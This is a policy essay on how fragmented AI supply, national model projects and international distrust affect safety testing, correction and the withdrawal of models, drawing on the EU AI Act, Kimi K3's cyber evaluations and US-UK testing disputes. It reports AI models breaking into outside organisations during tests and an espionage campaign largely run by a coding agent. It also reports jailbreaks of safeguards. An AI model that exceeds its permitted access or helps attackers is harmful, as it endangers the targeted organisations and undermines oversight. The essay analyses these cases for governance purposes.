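A government that uses several suppliers and keeps its own copy of an open-weight model is hard to cut off from AI, but it is also harder to protect from a dangerous model because no company can correct or withdraw every copy. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to Fable 5 within hours, against their wishes. That speed would have protected them if the model had been as dangerous as the US government feared.

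Supply is fragmented when users in different countries get their AI from suppliers that do not rely on one another. Rules are fragmented when each bloc writes its own law, and testing is fragmented when blocs do not accept each other's results. Supply is only partly fragmented so far, because most European chatbot users still use OpenAI and many national models are built on Llama or Qwen.

Whoever supplies a model, safety oversight needs five things:

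1. Testing before release, while the developer can still change the model.
2. Monitoring of how people use it.
3. Reporting of accidents and misuse to someone who can act.
4. Correction of faults.
5. Withdrawal, if correction fails.

Companies that host their own models are well placed to monitor how they are used. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have seen the activity.

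This kind of monitoring conflicts with the best protections for foreign users' data. If a provider keeps no prompts, it cannot search them for past misuse, and if it cannot read prompts at all, it will also miss misuse as it happens. The Lisbon hospital has good reasons to ask for both protections, but they would also help a spy avoid detection.

### A flaw found a month after release

Suppose a month after a model's release, a researcher in Porto finds a simple way around its safeguards that lets anyone use the model to help attack a hospital's network. The table compares three ways the model might reach its users.

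| | Closed model on the developer's servers | National model adapted from a foreign base | Open-weight model already downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns of the flaw | The developer, from the researcher or its own logs | The base model's developer, and the national team if someone tells it | The developer and whichever operators follow the news |
| Who must act | The developer | The national team, plus anyone running a copy it published | Every operator separately |
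| How a fix spreads | To all users at once | At once through a central service, slowly to other copies | When each operator installs it, if ever |
| What is still reversible | All future access | Access to the central service | New downloads from the main sites |

The developer of a closed model can block the trick with a filter, close the accounts that used it and search its logs for likely victims. It cannot undo the help the model gave during that month. This control also depends on one company's honesty and judgement, and foreign governments may learn of problems late. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post.

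Suppose Portugal had built a health chatbot by training Qwen further. The researcher would probably write to Alibaba, which may not know the Portuguese version exists. The Portuguese team would have to check whether its version has the same flaw, because its own training could have removed the flaw or made it worse. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model even on harmless text can weaken its safeguards. If Alibaba published a corrected base model, the team would have to repeat its adaptation and its tests. Meanwhile, it could filter or switch off its own service, but it would have no such control over copies that others had downloaded, and most national projects publish their weights.

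Moonshot cannot see who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, so it cannot warn them about a flaw. The operators may not know they are running it either. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies are buying software without realising that it relies on a Chinese model. Hugging Face could take down the download page and cloud companies could stop renting out the model, which would reach many ordinary users, but anyone who wanted the flawed version could keep their copy.

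How hard a flaw is to fix depends largely on whether the model's users want it fixed. If K3 instead miscalculated children's insulin doses, the Lisbon hospital would install the correction as soon as it heard of it. This would be much like a flaw in any other hospital software, and a register of who runs which model would do much to solve it. But a register would not stop people who prefer the faulty version from continuing to use it.

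### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights. Moonshot opened its online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model in the few days when their results could still have affected the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

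This is the assessment that found K3 well behind the best closed models on 41 Chrome flaws and a simulated company network. The Chrome test, ExploitBench, also gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. The network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. The table adds overall scores and a comparison with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The American ExploitBench average is from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

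| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which it achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack once, after four closed models had already done so. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it the task and initial access.

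They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. In a closed model, that would be a serious failing that the developer could correct, but it matters less in an open-weight model because people with the weights can often remove the safeguards. The model's raw ability is therefore the better guide to how dangerous it is.

The results have other caveats besides the American models' disabled safeguards. K3's overall rating is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes may have missed things K3 does well. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in.

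If K3 had matched the best closed models, neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing it four days later; only Moonshot itself or the Chinese government could have. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* thinks the Chinese government does not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities, and that K3 came out without close scrutiny.

That may be changing. In October Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. It aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A week earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

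Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small open-weight models. The models then withstood deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. Moonshot's aim also allows it to match the best closed models, which improve every few months. A good check would be whether K3.1 Pro scores below K3 on ExploitBench.

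### What national projects test

National model projects publish much less about safety, and what they publish varies widely. The Swiss developers of Apertus reported results on public tests of bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests. AI Singapore says in its notes on several SEA-LION models that they "have not been aligned for safety" and that developers should do their own safety training.

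The first version of the UAE's K2 Think came with scores for four areas of safety. They averaged 0.75 out of 1, and the lowest was 0.56, for cybersecurity and data protection. Within hours of the model's release, the security company Adversa AI reported bypassing its safeguards. South Korea's contest had no separate scoring category for safety.

Most of these tests show whether a model will refuse an obviously bad request. They show little about how much it could help a capable attacker, which the British and American institutes tried to measure for K3. Anthropic's tests of Mythos covered hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

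Lighter testing is reasonable for a model like Apertus, which is too weak to add much to what an attacker could do with K3. But it would not be enough for the frontier model that South Korea wants to build from 2027. Even at the speed of the older H100, the 10,000 chips South Korea plans to buy could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, more than Apertus's entire training used, and they will be faster than the H100. Ordinary errors matter even in weak models. A Portuguese hospital would want to know how often a national model gets a dose wrong, and none of these safety scores measure that.

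### What the EU requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 operations as a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than that. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such a model in the EU.

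Apertus, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the threshold, as do Falcon 180B and A.X K1. Grok 4 is about 50 times above it. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so the training text that would take it to the threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion tokens

Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen model behind one version of SEA-LION, so K3 is very probably above the threshold.

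Counting training operations is a convenient but crude way to measure a model's risk. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched two years later by an equally dangerous one trained with about an eighth as many. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model first.

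Makers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic technical information are exempt from the documentation duty but not the other two. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so K3 would not qualify even if Moonshot's custom licence counted as open source.

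Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a model maker's duties only if their own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Qwen model behind SEA-LION took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold would be 2.3 × 10^24. AI Singapore's additional training took about 2 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the threshold. If Portugal adapted Qwen in the same way, it would not count as the maker of a new model under the Act.

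This is sensible for small teams, which could not handle the paperwork, but it leaves a gap in the Porto example. If the Portuguese team's own fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards, Alibaba would not have caused the flaw, and the team would have no duty under these rules to look for it. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, might still apply to the hospital's chatbot.

### Who has signed the code of practice

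Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. When a company signs, the European Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

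Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the EU AI Act, but have to show their compliance in another way.

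OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models are the easiest to correct or withdraw, are therefore among the companies that have promised the most. Alibaba, whose models are the most downloaded, has promised nothing under the code.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it has caused, so under the incident rules a developer would not have to report the Porto researcher's discovery until someone had used it to do damage.

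### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with the companies as the office's preferred first step.

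According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, so the researcher in Porto would have somewhere besides the developer to report the flaw.

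The EU AI Office has few people to supervise AI models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

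The EU AI Office's first difficult cases involve models that escaped during testing. It sent information requests to OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

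Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. One obstacle is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies contain and use them. They blame the Hugging Face break-in on people who had reduced the models' safeguards inside a poorly isolated test environment. Any developer can have this kind of accident, so it can happen in more places when more developers have capable models.

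Even with more staff, the AI Office's powers would work best on closed models. It could order OpenAI to withdraw a model from the European market, where OpenAI has customers to lose. If it ordered Moonshot to stop offering K3, the copy in the Lisbon hospital's basement would keep running. Europeans who replace ChatGPT with a downloaded Chinese model to get out of the US government's reach therefore also lose much of the EU's protection.

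### The safety case for many suppliers

Having many suppliers may still be safer overall. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that restricting access to powerful models gains only a little time, because open models catch up within months. It also argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies and divert money from fixing vulnerable software. It favours open models and stronger defences instead.

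There is good evidence that having several suppliers improves continuity of service. If each of two suppliers is down one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both are down on about one day in ten thousand. Joint outages are more likely when the suppliers depend on the same model or infrastructure. Two national chatbots built on the same version of Llama can share a flaw, and two services on the same American cloud can go down together.

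The hospital needs only one working model, so each additional supplier makes its service slightly more reliable. But each one also makes misuse slightly easier, because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards. Suppose each of ten equally capable models has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that its developer missed. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

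The argument about power also has some support. The June order and the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic showed how much Washington can do when a few companies under its jurisdiction control the best models. But if customers who turn away from those companies depend on a steady supply of new Chinese models, some of that power moves to Beijing.

Published weights help independent inspectors. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models on its own servers, but the institutes testing K3 had to work within the limits of Moonshot's hosting. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. The Stimson Center argues that a large, diverse community may also find faults that a single company would miss, as happens with open-source software. The comparison is weaker for AI models because a volunteer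 reading a program can point to the faulty line and suggest a fix, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way.

There is also some evidence that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder. This is only one case, but it shows the advantage of a model that defenders can use without anyone's permission. Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The low price helps both hospitals testing their own networks and criminals trying to break into them.

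In hacking, the balance depends largely on how quickly defenders use the head start they get from closed models. AISI estimates that head start at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Software makers and hospitals with access to the best closed models can use the head start to find and fix flaws before everyone gets the same ability without safeguards. But foreign defenders lose it if Washington bars them from the closed models, as it did in June. Biological weapons are a harder problem for the Stimson Center's approach because vaccinating people takes far longer than patching software, a point Amodei made in arguing against the open-weights letter.

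## Whether distrustful states can agree on common safety standards

Countries can agree about test results and still disagree about AI rules. If Portugal and Singapore both accepted the British and American finding that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, Portugal could still ban the model from its hospitals while Singapore allowed it.

Portugal and Singapore could also agree on a rule but reach different decisions because they test models differently. Suppose both countries ban any model that can complete the attack, and a new model succeeds on 20% of its attempts. Portuguese testers who try once will probably see it fail and approve it. Singaporean testers who try ten times have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8^10), so they will probably ban it. Separate testing is worse for safety than separate rules, because a government that doesn't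 believe another's warning won't act on it.

Pessimists expect distrust of Washington to split both. Their argument has four steps:

1. When Washington controls a safety measure, foreigners see it as an instrument of American power.
2. Foreign governments therefore stop relying on American tests and promises.
3. Each bloc develops its own tests and rules.
4. Developers choose whichever bloc has the weakest rules.

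In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the first part of this argument. He compares the June 2026 order to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz and thinks other countries may now prefer sovereign AI even if it is worse, which could speed up fragmentation. But Froman is writing about who supplies AI, and countries could still agree on safety testing even if they rely on different suppliers.

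### British testers locked out twice

The June order gave foreign testers good reason to be suspicious. It shut out Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. In early July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would regain access. It also argued that shutting out foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis, because it weakens the evidence everyone would need.

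The June order barred AISI's testers only because it barred all foreigners, but in September the White House singled them out. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

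Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, so either the policy was new or American officials had tested that model first too.

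The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This only delays partners' access, and many governments would do the same to protect their own hospitals and banks. But it supports the first step in the pessimists' argument, since Washington used its control over safety testing to give the United States a head start.

The White House gave way after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Mythos 5.1 had by then been out for nearly six weeks. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of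 any outcome".

AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but only to models that companies offer in the EU. That power would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Governments have responded to these episodes mostly by asking for more access to American models. Britain lobbied to get its access back. Participants in a July discussion said that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, want reassurance that they will keep access to frontier models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

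Governments have also continued to cooperate on testing. In November 2024, institutes and offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement describes the members as bodies that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

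In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably also played a part, since the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute six months earlier. The new name implies a narrower role, because a body can measure models without recommending what to do about them, but the United States remained a member.

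It was still a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, weeks after the June order ended. The network had just finished its first joint guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs. Testers who followed it would be less likely to end up like the imaginary ones in Portugal and Singapore. Several other national institutes also use AISI's testing software, Inspect, which is open source, so a tester in Lisbon who distrusted the British could read the code.

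So distrust of Washington has not yet led its allies to reject American tests. This is little evidence of how rivals would behave, because China is not in the network. Members also do not have to accept each other's results. If AISI called a model dangerous, the French institute could use the same method and still insist on running its own test, provided it could get access to the model.

Shared testing methods also help least with the most serious risks. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on hacking and on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the questions. The US National Security Agency's tests for advanced hacking ability are classified for similar reasons. Foreign governments therefore have to trust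 the results without checking them for the risks that worry them most.

### Declarations from Bletchley to Geneva

States have made much less progress in agreeing on rules. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration about AI's risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main declaration, which was meant to promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *the new ai world order emerges in paris* (2025). Britain still ran one of the most active testing programmes in the world, so a government's refusal to sign is a poor guide to whether it will cooperate on tests.

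The United States, China and more than 80 other countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. But the declaration was voluntary, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France while the ban on Fable 5 was in force. They discussed sharing information about incidents, but their final texts left out the G7's own framework for developers to report how they manage risks.

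In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a working-level official who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive" system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It set no binding rules. The Dialogue's current mandate allows one more session, in New York in May 2027.

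Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently care more about getting AI than about restraining it, and would be hard to bring into a strict agreement even if they trusted the United States completely.

The UN's scientific panel is more likely to survive distrust. Its 40 experts come from every region, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warns that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Rival governments will find the panel easier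 to accept as a result, but so will governments that want to do nothing.

### Washington and Beijing

China is building its own institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation was mostly for show. A Chinese research academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models, though so far it has only issued the invitation. If this grew into a second network whose results the first one ignored, testing would split in the way the pessimists predict.

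The two governments have also started talking to each other. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

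Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls also continue (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

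An exchange of testing methods between Washington and Beijing would be much stronger evidence against the pessimists than anything American allies do together, but for now it is only something one minister expects. The incident channel is also vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

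### Whether developers look for weak rules

The claim that developers will choose the laxest regime is the weakest part of the pessimists' argument. A company can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers models offered in the EU wherever their makers are based. It could stay out of the European market, but it would lose many customers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead signed the EU's voluntary code. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training of its latest model, though no known rule required it to.

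Governments may be more likely than companies to compete in this way. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, partly because of worries about European competitiveness. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, though, not the making of frontier models. Two American states, California and New York, have instead coordinated their definitions of an AI incident so that companies' reports can be compared.

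A developer can avoid foreign scrutiny more easily by limiting who gets its model than by moving. No foreign government could inspect Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to Americans.

### What regulators did about the Boeing 737 MAX

Optimists reply that sharing test methods takes less trust than sharing control of a model, and that a country that trains its own testers can check what others tell it. Aviation gives some support to both arguments.

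Countries have agreed on common aviation standards since 1944, and the Soviet Union joined the system in 1970, during the Cold War. Regulators usually rely heavily on the safety certificate issued by the country where an aircraft's maker is based. Boeing's certificates come from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and badly damaged that trust. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. It emerged that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. European regulators then carried out their own review and test flights, and allowed the plane back in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

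So regulators tested separately for several years, but they kept the common standards, and nobody set up a rival system. Foreign regulators didn't have to trust the FAA because their own engineers could judge the plane. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count eleven countries that now have a body like AISI, so most countries still have none to judge AI models for them.

The comparison with aviation fails in three ways. Boeing had to open its plane to European inspectors to sell it in Europe, but Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI and still sell it in the United States. A regulator can ground every 737 MAX in its territory because each plane has a registration number and needs an airport, but it can't find every copy of Kimi K3. Airlines also all want safe planes, whereas some people want a model that can break into a hospital's network.

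### Who would have to agree to slow down

Some people want governments to go further and agree to limit frontier AI. Chatham House reports that in June Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments in September to "pace the frontier". Froman mentions the campaigner Andrea Miotti's proposal for a treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

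National AI projects appear to make agreement on common safety standards harder, because every new developer is another party to persuade and check. If every pair of countries had to check each other's compliance, two countries would need one arrangement and ten would need 45. An international inspectorate would reduce that number, but governments would have to trust the inspectors.

However, very few national projects are close enough to the frontier for a limit on training compute to affect them. An agreement banning training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American export rule that Washington never enforced, would not have stopped Switzerland's Apertus or South Korea's A.X K1. Apertus took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the limit, and A.X K1 took even less.

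That could change within a few years. The 10,000 chips that South Korea plans to buy could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months, even if they are no faster than H100s, and one of the EU's planned gigafactories could do so in about a month. The limit would also have to fall as methods improve. If the necessary computation keeps halving every eight months, the limit would have to drop to 6.25 × 10^24 operations after 32 months, and even a repeat of the Apertus run would exceed it.

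National projects are therefore a minor obstacle to common standards now, but could be a serious one by 2029. The two countries that matter most have not agreed on any limit, and including or excluding a minor developer, such as a Swiss university, would not change that.

National AI projects could also change what governments want. South Korea would be reluctant to stop a programme worth billions just as it was catching up. A country with no hope of catching up has less to lose, and might welcome a limit on the leaders if the country kept its access to existing models. But many governments ranked building their own capacity highly, so they would probably see a limit designed in Washington and Beijing as a way to keep everyone else behind.

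### Open weights under a limit

A limit on training would not remove models that companies had already published. If the United States and China agreed in 2027 to stop training stronger models, people could still train their copies of Kimi K3 further. A project that added 10^24 operations of training to K3 would look small, although K3 very probably took more than 10^25. The agreement would have to count the base model's training as well, and inspectors would need to know which base model a project had used. Training logs could help, as they did when the Korean start-up Upstage had to show that it had not copied a Chinese model.

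On the other hand, only a few companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and most of them are Chinese or American. Washington and Beijing could cover most of these models by agreeing on which abilities a published model should not have. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe suggested a more modest start, in which the two governments would cooperate on incidents involving open-weight models. If American testers found that a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could use the new channel to warn Beijing, which could order the developer to stop distributing it.

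Open weights also make it easier for distrustful countries to test a model together. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the international network's first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that seemingly minor differences in method can change the results. Any country with enough chips can repeat such a test on its own copy without asking Meta or the American government.
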